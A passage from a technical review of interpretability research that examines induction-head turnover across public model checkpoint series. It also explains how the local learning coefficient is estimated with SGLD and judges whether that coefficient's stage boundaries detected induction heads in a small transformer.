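The list of induction heads also depends on the date. Xu found that about two-thirds of the final induction heads had already passed the threshold within the first 0.3% to 2% of training, yet the early and final sets overlapped by only about a third. The overlap is smaller because early heads that later stopped being induction heads reduce it but don't affect the two-thirds figure.

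For Pythia 1B, Xu's figures are consistent with five induction heads at step 3,000, the first checkpoint with any, and three at the end, with two heads in both sets. Two-thirds of the final heads were therefore already present at step 3,000. The overlap, which is the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either, is two out of six, or one-third, because three early heads dropped out and one joined later.

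The other models have similar overlaps for different reasons. In OLMo 1B no head dropped out, and the overlap was low because the circuit started with fewer heads and grew. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. Its overlap of 0.29 fits five early heads and four final ones with two in common. Xu's text also describes the early result for OLMoE as two of the four, or half, and a recall of exactly two-thirds is impossible with four final heads. Early recall therefore varies more across models than the headline claim implies. All of these sets also depend on the threshold Xu chose, although the overlap stayed between 0.2 and 0.5 for thresholds from 30 to 100.

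Removing the heads showed that the turnover was real in Pythia but less complete in OLMoE. Xu measured how often each model completed the random pair correctly before and after ablating the heads that later dropped out:

| Heads that dropped out | Effect of removing them early | Effect of removing them at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | −10.2 percentage points | +0.3 |
| OLMoE | −10.3 | −4.0 |

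The three Pythia heads had become attention sinks and no longer contributed. In OLMoE, the two strongest early heads had instead come to attend to the previous occurrence of the current token, and removing one of them alone still had an effect. Xu interprets this as the heads taking on a different role in the same circuit. The evidence is thin, because only one model shows it and accuracy on this test is 4–5% in the finished models, which makes small differences hard to measure. But if this interpretation is right, a list of heads that pass the selectivity threshold misses some of the heads that contribute.

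Another reason for turnover is that some induction heads become function-vector heads, as Yin and Steinhardt describe. Xu did not screen for function-vector heads, so a head that changed this way would appear in Xu's data only as a lost induction head or under some other label.

Tigges and colleagues found the same kind of turnover in other circuits. One head in Pythia 160M began copying a name to the output at about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. The model's main head for predicting the next item in a sequence, such as "Friday" after "Thursday", lost that behaviour late in training just as another head gained it. The overall procedure was more stable for one task, working out that "John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". Across four model sizes, its three main steps stayed in place once the circuit had formed, even as the heads carrying them out changed.

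If a method claims to identify the heads involved in the transition, researchers should compare its answer with the heads that score highly at the same checkpoint. Comparing it with the finished model would penalise a method for finding the three early Pythia heads that later stopped scoring highly, even though removing them at the time lowered the model's accuracy by ten points.

### A reference date for each public series

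The prefix-matching score is the best basis for the reference date. It measures the new heads directly, it rises sharply, and anyone can compute it on every checkpoint a method uses. It should be used alongside a measure of copying, because six of the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores in the Hapax model lowered the probability of the token they attended to. The in-context learning score is a useful second check. Few-shot accuracy is unsuitable, and the bump in the loss is hard to locate with so few checkpoints.

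The reference should be the interval from the last checkpoint at which no head stands out to the first at which one clearly does. No comparison on the same checkpoints can be more precise than this. If a method signals a change at step 512 and an induction head passes the threshold by step 1,000, the method may have been early by anything from almost nothing to 488 steps. This uncertainty affects claims that a signal comes before the event. Xu reports that a spectral measure of one Pythia head rose at 0.54 billion tokens, twelve times earlier than the formation date of 6.3 billion. With a formation date of 2.1 billion, the lead is at most a factor of four.

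For Pythia as a whole, step 1,000 is a defensible date, with an error of about a factor of two (roughly 1 to 4 billion tokens). For the 1B model, the range is narrower, from step 512 to step 1,000. A signal between steps 256 and 512 would be early but not clearly wrong, because the formula puts the start of the rise at about step 390.

The OLMo models are much less useful for dating. The OLMo 1B release that Xu studied has no checkpoint before step 1,000, at 2.1 billion tokens. Xu reports that the induction function appeared at about 10 billion tokens and that three heads had passed the threshold by 23 billion. But another of Xu's results has one of the final three heads past the threshold at the first checkpoint. An overlap of one-third is also consistent with one early head among the final three. The transition may therefore have begun before the first public checkpoint. OLMoE's first checkpoint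 comes at step 5,000, or about 21 billion tokens, and at least five heads have already passed the threshold by then.

Newer OLMo series do not appear to fill the gap. The checkpoints that Shirin Abkenar and colleagues selected for OLMo 2 7B start at step 1,000. Their OLMo 3 7B checkpoints skip from step 0 to step 1,000, and they note that the release lacks checkpoints from the earliest phase of learning. Both runs process about 4 million tokens per step, so step 1,000 comes after about 4 billion tokens. Aoyama and colleagues' formula would put the start of the transition in such runs at about 1 billion tokens, which suggests that it comes before step 1,000 in both. This evidence is weak because the formula's estimate was several times too early for the Anthropic models.

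An older series is more promising. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models trained five small GPT-2 models from different random starting points. The checkpoints that Shirin Abkenar and colleagues used include steps 10, 50, 100, 150, 200, 500 and 1,000, and each step processes about 0.52 million tokens. The formula fits this architecture best and predicts that the rise starts at about step 780. Five runs would also show how much the date varies by chance, which a single Pythia run cannot.

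| Series | Early checkpoints | Defensible reference date |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, all sizes | 256, 512, 1,000, 2,000 | Step 1,000, within a factor of two |
| Pythia 1B | The same | Between steps 512 and 1,000 |
| OLMo 1B | 1,000, then 5,000 in Xu's selection | Only an upper limit, about 10 billion tokens |
| OLMoE | 5,000 | Only an upper limit, about 21 billion tokens |
| OLMo 2 7B | 1,000 in the selection above | None yet, and probably started before step 1,000 |
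| OLMo 3 7B | 0, 1,000 | None yet, and probably started between these two |
| Stanford GPT-2 small | 200, 500, 1,000 in the selection above | None yet, with a predicted start at about step 780 |

Researchers who need a more precise date have to use models trained for the purpose. Şahin and colleagues saved both of their main models every 100 steps (210 million tokens) and published the checkpoints. Their ordinary model is close to a second Pythia 1B, with ten times as many checkpoints between steps 1,000 and 2,000 and several between 512 and 1,000, where the public Pythia series has none. A date from this model would not transfer exactly to the public one, but its checkpoints would show how long the transition takes under Pythia's settings. The Hapax model provides a comparison run in which most of the transition does not happen.

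## What is the local learning coefficient, and how is it estimated?

One way to study a model's development is to estimate a single number, the local learning coefficient (LLC), at every checkpoint and look for changes in the resulting curve. The LLC measures how many directions in parameter space the data constrain near a trained model. It comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for statistical models, such as neural networks, in which many different parameter settings give the same predictions. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) defined the local version and gave a practical way to estimate it. Unlike the prefix-matching score, the LLC does not depend on a guess about what the model is learning. However, a change in the LLC doesn't show what changed in the model, and the estimates that researchers can compute may differ a good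 deal from the quantity in the definition.

### Counting directions by volume

Suppose a checkpoint sits at a local minimum of the loss. If we let the loss rise by up to a small amount ε, some region of nearby parameter settings stays within that allowance. Call its volume V(ε). As ε shrinks towards zero, the volume shrinks too, and the LLC, written λ, is the exponent that describes how fast:

V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ

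Here c is a constant. Making the allowance 100 times smaller divides the volume by 100^λ. In some cases the formula also contains a power of log(1/ε), which changes the volume much more slowly and doesn't affect λ.

With a single parameter *w*, the volume is just a length:

- **Quadratic direction, loss *w*².** The loss stays below ε between −√ε and √ε, a length of 2√ε, so λ is 1/2. Tightening ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 cuts the length from 0.2 to 0.02.
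- **Quartic direction, loss *w*⁴.** The length is 2ε^(1/4), so λ is 1/4. The same tightening cuts the length only from 0.63 to 0.2.
- **Unused direction, loss 0.** Every value is allowed, the length never shrinks, and λ is 0.

When each parameter contributes its own separate term to the loss, their contributions to the LLC add up. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, give several examples:

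| Loss near the checkpoint | Directions | LLC |
|---|---|---|
| *w*₁² + *w*₂² | Two quadratic | 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 |
| *w*₁² + *w*₂², with *w*₃ unused | Two quadratic, one unused | 1/2 + 1/2 + 0 = 1 |
| *w*₁² + *w*₂⁴ + *w*₃⁴ | One quadratic, two quartic | 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1 |
| *w*₁² × *w*₂⁴ | Two that interact | 1/4 |

In the last example, the loss is zero along both axes, so the low-loss region is a thin strip around each. As ε shrinks, one strip narrows as ε^(1/2) and the other as ε^(1/4). The second narrows more slowly and soon makes up nearly all the volume, so the LLC is its exponent, 1/4.

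In a classical statistical model, the loss rises quadratically in every parameter direction around its minimum, so the local learning coefficient (LLC) is half the number of parameters. Neural networks have many directions in which the loss rises more slowly or not at all, so their LLC is lower.

The LLC depends on how fast the allowed interval shrinks as ε falls, not on how steep the loss is. If the loss is 100*w*² instead of *w*², the interval is ten times shorter at every ε but shrinks at the same rate, so the LLC is still 1/2. More familiar measures of flatness use the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which does depend on steepness. The LLC can distinguish a quartic direction from an unused one, but the Hessian can't, because both have a second derivative of zero. Lau and colleagues proved that the LLC stays the same under any smooth, reversible change of parameters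 that preserves the loss.

A higher LLC means that a model's parameters have less freedom, not that its behaviour is more complicated in any absolute sense. Lau and colleagues illustrate this with a one-parameter model that computes *w*⁸ × *f*₁ + (1 − *w*⁸) × *f*₂, where *f*₁ is a simple function and *f*₂ is a random lookup table. The simple function has an LLC of 1/2 and the lookup table only 1/16, because *w*⁸ barely changes near *w* = 0, so the model's output stays close to *f*₂.

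### Why learning might come in stages

The LLC matters in singular learning theory because of a formula for Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner does not settle on one parameter setting. It assigns a probability to every region of parameter space and updates these probabilities as data arrive. The free energy of a region is the negative logarithm of the probability it receives, up to a constant that is the same for every region, so the learner favours regions with low free energy. After *n* data points, Watanabe's formula gives

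free energy ≈ *n* × loss + λ × log *n*

where the loss and λ are those of the best setting in the region. The first term rewards fitting the data and the second penalises regions that pin down many directions. Because *n* grows faster than log *n*, the learner tolerates a higher LLC as data accumulate.

Suppose region B has a loss 0.01 nats lower than region A but an LLC higher by 10. After 8,000 data points, B's better fit lowers its free energy by 80 relative to A's, and its higher LLC raises it by 90, so the learner favours A by about 19,000 to 1. After 10,000 data points, the better fit lowers it by 100 and the higher LLC raises it by 92, so the learner favours B by about 2,700 to 1. The learner therefore switches abruptly from A to B even though data arrive steadily, and at the switch the loss falls and the LLC rises.

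Hoogland and colleagues propose that something similar happens when an optimiser trains a transformer. They therefore estimate the LLC throughout training and place the boundaries between stages at plateaus, where the LLC curve briefly flattens.

They acknowledge that the step from Bayesian learning to ordinary training is an analogy. The formula uses the number of data points rather than training steps, and an optimiser follows a single path instead of weighing all regions at once. Their main support is earlier work on small autoencoders, in which both kinds of learning jumped between solutions and the estimated LLC jumped too. The formula also gives little reason to expect the LLC to fall during training. A region with both a lower loss and a lower LLC would have the lower free energy from the start, so a Bayesian learner would not normally reach it late.

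### The estimator

Nobody can measure V(ε) directly in a space with millions of dimensions. Lau and colleagues instead sample parameter settings near the checkpoint, favouring those with low loss, and measure how much worse the samples are than the checkpoint itself:

LLC estimate = *n*β × (average loss of sampled settings − loss at the checkpoint)

The inverse temperature β sets how strongly the sampling favours low loss, because the probability of drawing a parameter setting is proportional to exp(−*n*β × loss).

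To see why this recovers the exponent, suppose the volume grows exactly as ε^λ. The density of volume at excess loss ε is then proportional to ε^(λ−1), and sampling weights it by exp(−*n*βε). The average excess loss under this weighted density is λ/(*n*β), so multiplying by *n*β gives λ. For a single quadratic direction, the samples' loss exceeds the checkpoint's by 1/(2*n*β) on average, so the estimate is 1/2.

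Watanabe proved in 2013 that an estimate of this kind is correct on average as *n* becomes very large, if β is proportional to 1/log *n* and some technical conditions hold. The proof assumes that the samples come from a closed region around the minimum. Lau and colleagues replace the region's boundary with a soft pull towards the checkpoint, whose strength γ they call the localization. The probability of a setting is then proportional to exp(−*n*β × loss − (γ/2) × squared distance from the checkpoint).

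They draw the samples with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is ordinary gradient descent on small batches of data with random noise added. Each step changes the parameters *w* by

Δ*w* = −(η/2) × [*n*β × gradient of the batch loss + γ × (*w* − checkpoint)] + noise

where η is the step size and the noise is a normal random number for each parameter, with variance η. The gradient pushes the parameters downhill, the localization term pulls them back towards the checkpoint, and the noise keeps them from settling. One estimate then goes as follows:

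1. Start a chain at the checkpoint.
2. Pick a batch, record its loss, and take one SGLD step.
3. Repeat for hundreds or thousands of steps.
4. Discard the early part of the chain, before the loss has stopped rising.
5. Average the remaining losses, subtract the checkpoint's loss, and multiply by *n*β.

Some researchers run several chains and average the results. Lau and colleagues checked the method on deep linear networks, a simple kind of network, with 100,000 to 100 million parameters. The table compares their settings with those Hoogland and colleagues used for a two-layer language model.

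| Setting | Two-layer language model | Deep linear networks |
|---|---|---|
| Step size η | 0.001 | 0.00000002 to 0.0000001 |
| *n*β | 21.7 | About 72,000 |
| Localization γ | 100 | 1 |
| Chains | 20 | 1 |
| Steps per chain | 200 | 50,000, of which the last 10% count |
| Batch size | 100 | 500 |

Lau and colleagues found that step size is the sampler setting that matters most. If the steps are too small, the chain has not spread out by the time it ends, and the estimate is too low. If they are too large, the chain becomes unstable, and the estimate is too high or the numbers overflow. To check the step size, they compute how often an exact version of the sampler would have accepted the steps, and aim for 90–95%. A low acceptance rate calls for smaller steps, although their paper mistakenly advises larger ones.

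The theoretically recommended inverse temperature is β = 1/log *n*, which makes *n*β about 72,000 for a million data points. Such a large multiplier requires a small step size, so the chains need many more steps to explore. Hoogland and colleagues therefore replace *n* with the batch size, which gives 100/log 100, or 21.7, but the samples then reach much higher losses. At this setting, an estimate of 50 means that the sampled models' loss is on average 2.3 nats higher than the checkpoint's, several times the size of the in-context learning that appears during the induction transition. This is far from the limit in which the coefficient is defined, where the excess loss goes to zero.

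The localization strength γ sets how strongly the chain is pulled toward the checkpoint. If the pull is too weak, the chain can drift to a point with lower loss than the checkpoint, which makes the estimate negative. If it is too strong, the chain barely responds to the shape of the loss. Lau and colleagues suggest a γ between 1 and 10 for problematic chains. The effect of the pull depends on its strength relative to *n*β, and by that measure localization is about 300,000 times stronger in the language model than in the deep linear networks.

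**Chains and batches.** Twenty chains of 200 steps require 4,000 gradient computations per checkpoint. For a language model with about 3 million parameters, computing a full curve took Hoogland and colleagues about 200 hours on one A100 graphics processor. They reused the same random noise and the same batches at every checkpoint, which makes the curve smoother, so its smoothness is little evidence that each point is accurate.

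### A case with one parameter

A model with one parameter shows what these settings do to the answer. Let the loss be *a* × *w*², with the checkpoint at *w* = 0. The true LLC is 1/2 for any positive *a*. The sampling distribution is proportional to exp(−*n*β*aw*² − γ*w*²/2), a normal distribution with variance 1/(2*n*β*a* + γ). The average loss is *a* times this variance, so

LLC estimate = *n*β*a* / (2*n*β*a* + γ)

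Without localization, γ is 0 and the estimate is exactly 1/2. With *n*β = 21.7 and γ = 100, it depends on *a*. The third column below allows for the fact that SGLD moves in steps of finite size, here 0.001, and assumes a long chain and exact gradients:

| Steepness *a* | Estimate with perfect sampling | Estimate with SGLD steps | True LLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.5 |
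| 50 | 0.48 | 1.11 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 0.49 | Chain diverges | 0.5 |

In gentle directions, the localization holds the parameter so close to the checkpoint that the loss hardly rises, so the estimate is too low. A direction contributes half its true value when *a* is about 2.3. In steep directions, each SGLD step overshoots the minimum, which spreads the samples too widely and inflates the estimate. When *a* is above about 90, the overshoot grows with every step. One formula in Hoogland and colleagues' appendix halves the pull towards the checkpoint, which would raise the 0.15 to 0.23 but leave the pattern the same.

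Strong localization therefore makes the estimate depend on curvature, although the LLC itself does not. If training made the loss steeper in some directions without constraining any new ones, the estimate would rise even though the true LLC stayed constant.

The estimate is worse for quartic directions. For a loss of *w*⁴, perfect sampling at the same settings gives about 0.006 instead of 0.25, which is almost indistinguishable from an unused direction. The LLC's main advantage over the Hessian is that it can tell these two apart, and at these settings the estimate barely does. With the settings that Lau and colleagues used for deep linear networks, perfect sampling would give 0.50 for all four quadratic cases and 0.25 for the quartic one.

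A real network has steep, gentle and flat directions, and the estimate combines them all. A rise in the estimate therefore does not by itself show that the data constrain more directions, since directions that were already constrained may have become steeper. A developmental method may not need to distinguish these causes, because a sudden steepening may also reflect a real change in the model.

### Assumptions that fail in practice

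The definition requires a local minimum, but a checkpoint from the middle of training is usually not at one. The loss still slopes downwards in some direction, and the chain follows the slope. In the one-parameter case, a constant slope *b* contributes −(*n*β*b*)²/γ to the estimate, which is −4.7 when *n*β = 21.7, γ = 100 and *b* = 1. Raising γ to 300 shrinks this contribution to −1.6. This explains why Hoogland and colleagues obtained stable estimates throughout training once the localization was strong enough, but stronger localization also makes the estimate depend more on curvature.

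SGLD is also not guaranteed to draw the right samples. The existing proofs require that the gradient grow no faster than in proportion to the distance travelled, or impose some similar limit. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, proved that deep linear networks with two or more layers violate these conditions. The loss of such a network with *N* layers is a polynomial of degree 2*N* in the parameters, so for two layers the gradient can grow as the cube of the distance. Earlier work showed that a close relative of SGLD, which uses the full data instead of batches, diverges when the gradient grows faster than linearly. Hitchcock and Hoogland write that it is an open theoretical problem why SGLD still gives useful answers close to a checkpoint.

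Other gaps are smaller or harder to assess. Lau and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that the soft pull gives the same coefficient as a hard boundary under suitable conditions on γ. The theory also assumes that all the best parameter settings in the region make identical predictions. This is a special case of a broader condition, and Lau and colleagues consider it unclear whether real data meet that condition. The theory also treats data points as independent, but the usual language-model loss averages over overlapping pieces of the same text. Hoogland and colleagues compared this loss with one that avoids the overlap and found no significant difference in the estimates.

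### Checks against known answers

Because the estimator departs from the theory in so many ways, it has to be tested on models whose true LLC is known. The largest such models are deep linear networks, which only multiply their input by several matrices in turn. A single matrix could do the same computation, so many different settings of the network's parameters compute the same function. For example, with two layers of one number each and a target of 1, the loss is (*w*₁*w*₂ − 1)². The best settings form a curve along which one number can grow as the other shrinks, and the LLC is 1/2 even though there are two parameters. In 2024, Miki Aoyagi published a formula for the lowest LLC among the best settings of any deep linear network.

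Lau and colleagues generated random deep linear networks at six sizes, from about 1,000 to 100 million parameters, and ran between 54 and 100 experiments per size. Their estimates closely followed the values from Aoyagi's formula across this range, both at the exact solutions and at solutions found by ordinary training, which is the more realistic case. However, they evaluated the estimator at randomly chosen solutions, whose LLC may be higher than the minimum that the formula gives. They also tuned the settings separately for each size, and some chains diverged.

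Hitchcock and Hoogland removed the first of these weaknesses by constructing solutions whose LLC they could calculate exactly. Some were generic, meaning solutions of no special kind, and others were the most degenerate ones, with the lowest possible LLC. In networks of up to about 10,000 parameters, plain SGLD was accurate at the generic solutions but gave estimates that were too low and more scattered at the most degenerate ones. Increasing the step size mainly made more chains fail. A model could become more or less degenerate as it trains, so part of a measured change in the LLC across checkpoints could come from a change in the sampler's error.

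Hitchcock and Hoogland also compared five samplers on degenerate solutions in networks of 100,000 to 100 million parameters. At the step sizes where plain SGLD was right on average, a substantial share of its chains diverged. SGLD with RMSProp preconditioning, which adjusts each parameter's step size to the recent size of its gradients, worked best for large networks. It was accurate over a wider range of step sizes, and when the steps were too large it failed in obvious ways, with overflows or impossibly high estimates. However, it consistently overestimated the LLC at the generic solutions in small networks, for reasons they could not explain.

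For a developmental method, ordering two checkpoints correctly matters more than estimating either value exactly. Hitchcock and Hoogland therefore also counted how often pairs of estimates were in the correct order. In the larger networks, the preconditioned sampler ordered pairs well over a wider range of step sizes than plain SGLD, including steps too small for accurate values. They then tracked individual attention heads while a four-layer transformer without MLPs trained on ordinary text. The preconditioned sampler gave consistent curves, unlike plain SGLD. The true LLC of those heads is unknown, so this comparison tests the stability of the estimates but not their accuracy.

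Deep linear networks are also an easier test than they look, because their LLC always equals half the number of independent directions that lead away from the set of best solutions. In general the LLC can be lower. The loss *w*⁴, for example, has one such direction but an LLC of 1/4. Deep linear networks therefore can't be used to test whether an estimator handles these cases. In *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*, Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara (2026) give an algorithm that calculates the exact coefficient for any polynomial loss in two parameters, including losses with quartic and interacting directions. They propose using the results to calibrate samplers. Networks have far more than two parameters, but a sampler that fails on these losses is unlikely to be right in a network.

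The settings also differ. Lau and colleagues used weak localization and a large *n*β in their successful checks, while Hoogland and colleagues used strong localization and a small *n*β to estimate the LLC of their language model. The checks therefore support the estimator in principle, but not its particular estimates for the language model.

Nobody knows the true LLC of a large transformer, so estimates for these models can only be checked indirectly. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, argued that a model with a higher LLC should be harder to compress, because its parameters need more precision. They tested this on checkpoints of public Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Models with higher estimates tended to tolerate less compression for the same increase in loss. When the researchers compressed the models by storing each parameter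 with fewer bits, the relationship was linear over much of training. This is evidence that the estimates track a real property of the models, but weaker evidence that the property is the LLC. Rounding the parameters also does more damage where the loss is steep, so a measure of curvature might show much the same relationship.

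## Does the coefficient find the event in small transformers?

In a small language model that Hoogland and colleagues trained, the LLC curve started rising just as induction heads began to form. They divided training into stages at the curve's plateaus, then looked for what else had changed in each stage. The result counts in favour of the method, but the induction signal was much smaller than the signals from earlier changes, an unexplained fall in the curve came just before it, and all the evidence comes from one research group.

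### The experiment

The model has two layers of eight attention heads, no MLPs and about 3.4 million parameters. Hoogland and colleagues chose this design because Olsson and colleagues had already analysed models of the same kind. They trained it for 50,000 steps, or about 5.1 billion tokens, on text from the Pile, a public dataset also used to train Pythia. They kept the learning rate constant, so a bend in the curves can't come from a change in the learning rate, as it might in Anthropic's runs.

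They saved a checkpoint every 10 steps and used one in ten of these for most of the analysis. That leaves about a hundred checkpoints between steps 6,500 and 17,000, when the induction circuit formed. Training the model took about six hours on one graphics processor, and estimating the LLC curve took about 200.

They also trained a much smaller transformer, with about 52,000 parameters, on a regression task. Each sequence contains inputs and outputs from a new linear function, and the model has to predict the next output. Several of their reliability checks used only this regression model, so those checks are weaker evidence about the language model.

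### From a curve to stages

Hoogland and colleagues find the plateaus that mark their stage boundaries in three steps:

1. Fit a smooth curve through the noisy LLC estimates with a Gaussian process, a standard smoothing method.
2. Compute the slope of this curve against the logarithm of the step number, because the LLC changes more and more slowly as training goes on.
3. Place a boundary wherever the slope crosses zero, and wherever it comes closest to zero without crossing, provided that it is below a chosen tolerance.

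A peak or trough in the LLC counts as a boundary at any tolerance, because the slope crosses zero there. In the language model, the LLC peaked at step 6,500 and reached a trough at step 8,500. At steps 900 and 17,000 its rise only slowed temporarily, so these steps count as boundaries only if the tolerance is loose enough. The start of the induction stage, at step 8,500, is therefore better established than its end, at step 17,000.

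Using log time also affects only these pauses. The slope in log time is the slope per step multiplied by the step number, so a rise of 0.0001 per step becomes a slope of 0.09 at step 900 and 1.7 at step 17,000. The same slow rise could be classified as a plateau early in training but not later.

Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries depend on the checkpoint spacing, the amount of smoothing, the time scale and the tolerance. In an earlier version of their work, *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024), they loosened the tolerance for the regression model, and several more candidate boundaries appeared.

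Checkpoint spacing would matter most with a public series of checkpoints. The LLC fell for only 2,000 steps, during which the step number grew by about 30%. Around Pythia's induction transition, the step number roughly doubles from one public checkpoint to the next, so a dip this short would usually fall between two checkpoints. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025), which used a related method, found Pythia's public checkpoints too sparse between steps 1,000 and 10,000 and used a newly trained 14-million-parameter Pythia model instead, saved every 100 steps.

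### What changed in each stage

| Stage | Steps | Change in loss (nats) | Change in LLC | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Model learns which token tends to follow which (bigrams) |
| 2 | 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Model starts using word order and learns common three- and four-token sequences |
| 3 | 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Previous-token heads begin to form |
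| 4 | 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads form and in-context learning improves |
| 5 | 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | No event found |

Hoogland and colleagues linked stages 3 and 4 to the induction circuit by scoring individual heads on random sequences. Two first-layer heads attended increasingly to the preceding token during stages 3 and 4. The prefix-matching scores of two second-layer heads rose during stage 4, as the in-context learning score improved. Stage 4 runs from 0.87 to 1.74 billion tokens, which overlaps the 1 to 3 billion that Olsson and colleagues give for their small models. Aoyama and colleagues' formula would have put the start of the rise in prefix-matching scores at about step 1,400, roughly six times too early, so it can't replace scores measured on the run itself.

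The 2024 version defines the prefix-matching score in the usual way, as attention from the second "lamp" to "seven" in "lamp, seven, ..., lamp". An appendix to the 2025 version instead describes it as attention to the earlier "lamp", which would pick out a different kind of head. This is probably only a wording error, because the two heads also behave like induction heads in later work on the same model.

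The circuit formed in a different order from the one Muşat and colleagues proved for their synthetic task, in which the previous-token head emerges last. In natural text, a previous-token head helps predict common three-token sequences even before any induction head exists, so it can form early in training.

The two halves of the circuit also began to connect well before stage 3. Hoogland and colleagues measured how strongly the matrix that computes a second-layer head's keys reads from the directions a first-layer head writes to. For the future induction heads, this measure began to rise near the start of stage 2, thousands of steps before their attention patterns changed. The LLC rose throughout stage 2 as well, but the model was learning so much else then that the rise can't be attributed to the circuit.

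In the 2024 version, Hoogland and colleagues also applied principal component analysis to the model's outputs over training and looked for sharp turns that appeared in several projections at once. The 2025 version leaves this method out. They found turns at steps 7,000 and 17,700, 500 and 700 steps after two of the LLC boundaries. They found none near step 8,500, where the prefix-matching scores start to rise, so this method gives better evidence for the end of the induction stage than for its start.

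Hoogland and colleagues found no significant change in Stage 5, which covers two-thirds of training, but they don't claim that their list of changes is complete. The small rise in the LLC might come from gradual improvement, something they did not measure, or noise, and the experiment does not distinguish between these.

### How strong is the induction signal?

The LLC rose by 8.62 in the induction stage (stage 4) and by 48.9 in the first two stages together. A researcher who looked only for the largest changes would have found the model learning bigrams and common sequences, and probably missed induction heads. The difference is smaller after adjusting for each stage's length in log time, because stage 4 covers exactly one doubling of the step number and stage 2 covers almost three.

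| Stage | Fall in loss per doubling of steps | Change in LLC per doubling of steps |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.43 | +7.9 |
| 3 | 0.47 | −4.1 |
| 4 | 0.40 | +8.6 |
| 5 | 0.22 | +1.1 |

From stage 2 to stage 4, the loss fell at a nearly constant average rate, while the LLC rose, fell and rose again. This is the best argument that the LLC provides information that the loss does not. Hoogland and colleagues also saw a noticeable bump in the loss after the LLC fell, so the transition was visible in the loss, but the LLC separated the stages much more clearly.

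The numbers also show where the signal comes from. At these settings, the LLC estimate is 21.7 times the gap between the sampled settings' average loss and the checkpoint's own. In stage 4, the checkpoint's loss fell by 0.40 nats. If the sampled settings had not improved at all, the estimate would have risen by 21.7 × 0.40, or 8.7, and the actual rise was 8.62. The sampled settings were therefore almost exactly as bad at the end of the stage as at the start. The sampler's noise seems to have wiped out everything the model gained in stage 4, including whatever it gained from induction heads. In stage 3, by the same calculation, the sampled settings improved by 0.25 nats and the checkpoint by only 0.18, so the LLC fell. (The calculation is approximate, because the losses in the table come from a separate test set.)

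This fits the idea that new structure constrains more directions in parameter space, since a circuit that stops working after small parameter changes leaves few directions free. But it doesn't identify the structure, because any improvement that the noise destroys would raise the estimate by the same amount for the same fall in loss, whether or not a new circuit produced it. The link to induction heads comes from the head scores.

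### The unexplained fall

The LLC fell during stage 3, while the first half of the induction circuit was forming. Someone who expected new structure to raise the LLC would have concluded that the model was becoming simpler. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that the fall may come from interactions between heads, but did not investigate further.

A fall in the LLC may reflect a real change in the model rather than an error. In the regression model, the LLC fell by 12.3 in one stage and by 44.1 in the next, while many weights in the normalisation layers, which rescale the model's internal vectors, shrank towards zero. When such a weight reaches zero, other parameters stop affecting the output, so the data constrain fewer directions in parameter space. Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that this explains part of the fall. They offer no comparable explanation for the language model.

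The LLC also fell in a one-layer language model, which cannot form an induction head. This is a reason not to treat the fall as a sign of the induction circuit. The one-layer model's LLC fell between steps 400 and 900, and a bump in the loss followed. Hoogland and colleagues did not look closely into why. At step 900, both models matched bigram statistics most closely, began to depend on positional information and started to improve on common sequences. A fall in the LLC before a bump in the loss may therefore be a general feature of small transformers.

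The one-layer model would also make a good negative control for steps 8,500 to 17,000, when the two-layer model formed its induction heads. If the one-layer model's LLC curve also turned upwards then, the match in the two-layer model would mean little. Hoogland and colleagues instead use the one-layer model to show that early training looks similar with one layer and with two. They used a step size and a localization strength three times as large for it as for the two-layer model, so the sizes of the two curves are not directly comparable.

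### Do the boundaries hold up?

Hoogland and colleagues compared five runs with different starting points and data orders. The first four stages appeared in every run, including the short fall in the LLC, so the fall is unlikely to be sampling noise in a single curve. In three of the five runs, the last stage split into two additional stages. They also saw signs of a further split in their main run, but drew no conclusions because LLC estimates are noisy late in training. For the extra runs they present the loss and LLC curves, so the match with head scores rests mainly on the main run. The last-stage boundaries that appeared in only some runs are the best candidates for false alarms, since nobody has linked them to any change in the model.

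**Reused noise.** Using the same sampler noise and batches at every checkpoint is a reasonable way to compare neighbouring checkpoints, since much of the error is the same in both and cancels out. But an unusual noise sequence would affect the whole curve. When they used different noise at each checkpoint of the regression model, the curve became rougher but kept its shape, and the two curves were hard to tell apart until late in training.

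For the regression model, repeating the estimate with different noise gave a standard deviation of 4.2, averaged over training. The LLC changed by 149 in that model's largest stage but by only 3.56 in its last, which is less than that standard deviation. No equivalent figure is available for the language model, and the 4.2 doesn't carry over because the settings differ, but the LLC changes there are 8.62 and −1.57. Repeating the whole curve with a few other noise sequences would show whether the boundaries at 6,500 and 8,500 move.

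Hoogland and colleagues tracked curvature in the regression model, using the Hessian's trace and largest eigenvalues, and found that these missed three of the four stage boundaries. If the Hessian measures had given the same stages, the LLC would have no clear advantage over them, since they are more familiar measures of flatness. The LLC and the curvature also moved in opposite directions for part of training. From about step 20,000, for example, the LLC was still rising while the curvature fell.

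They did not repeat this comparison for the language model, where curvature is more likely to affect the estimate. Strong localization makes the estimate depend on curvature, and localization was about 23 times stronger, relative to the influence of the data, in the language model than in the regression model. The regression result therefore shows that the LLC can differ from curvature, but not that it differs at the settings used to detect the induction heads.

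### Which came first, the boundaries or the scores?

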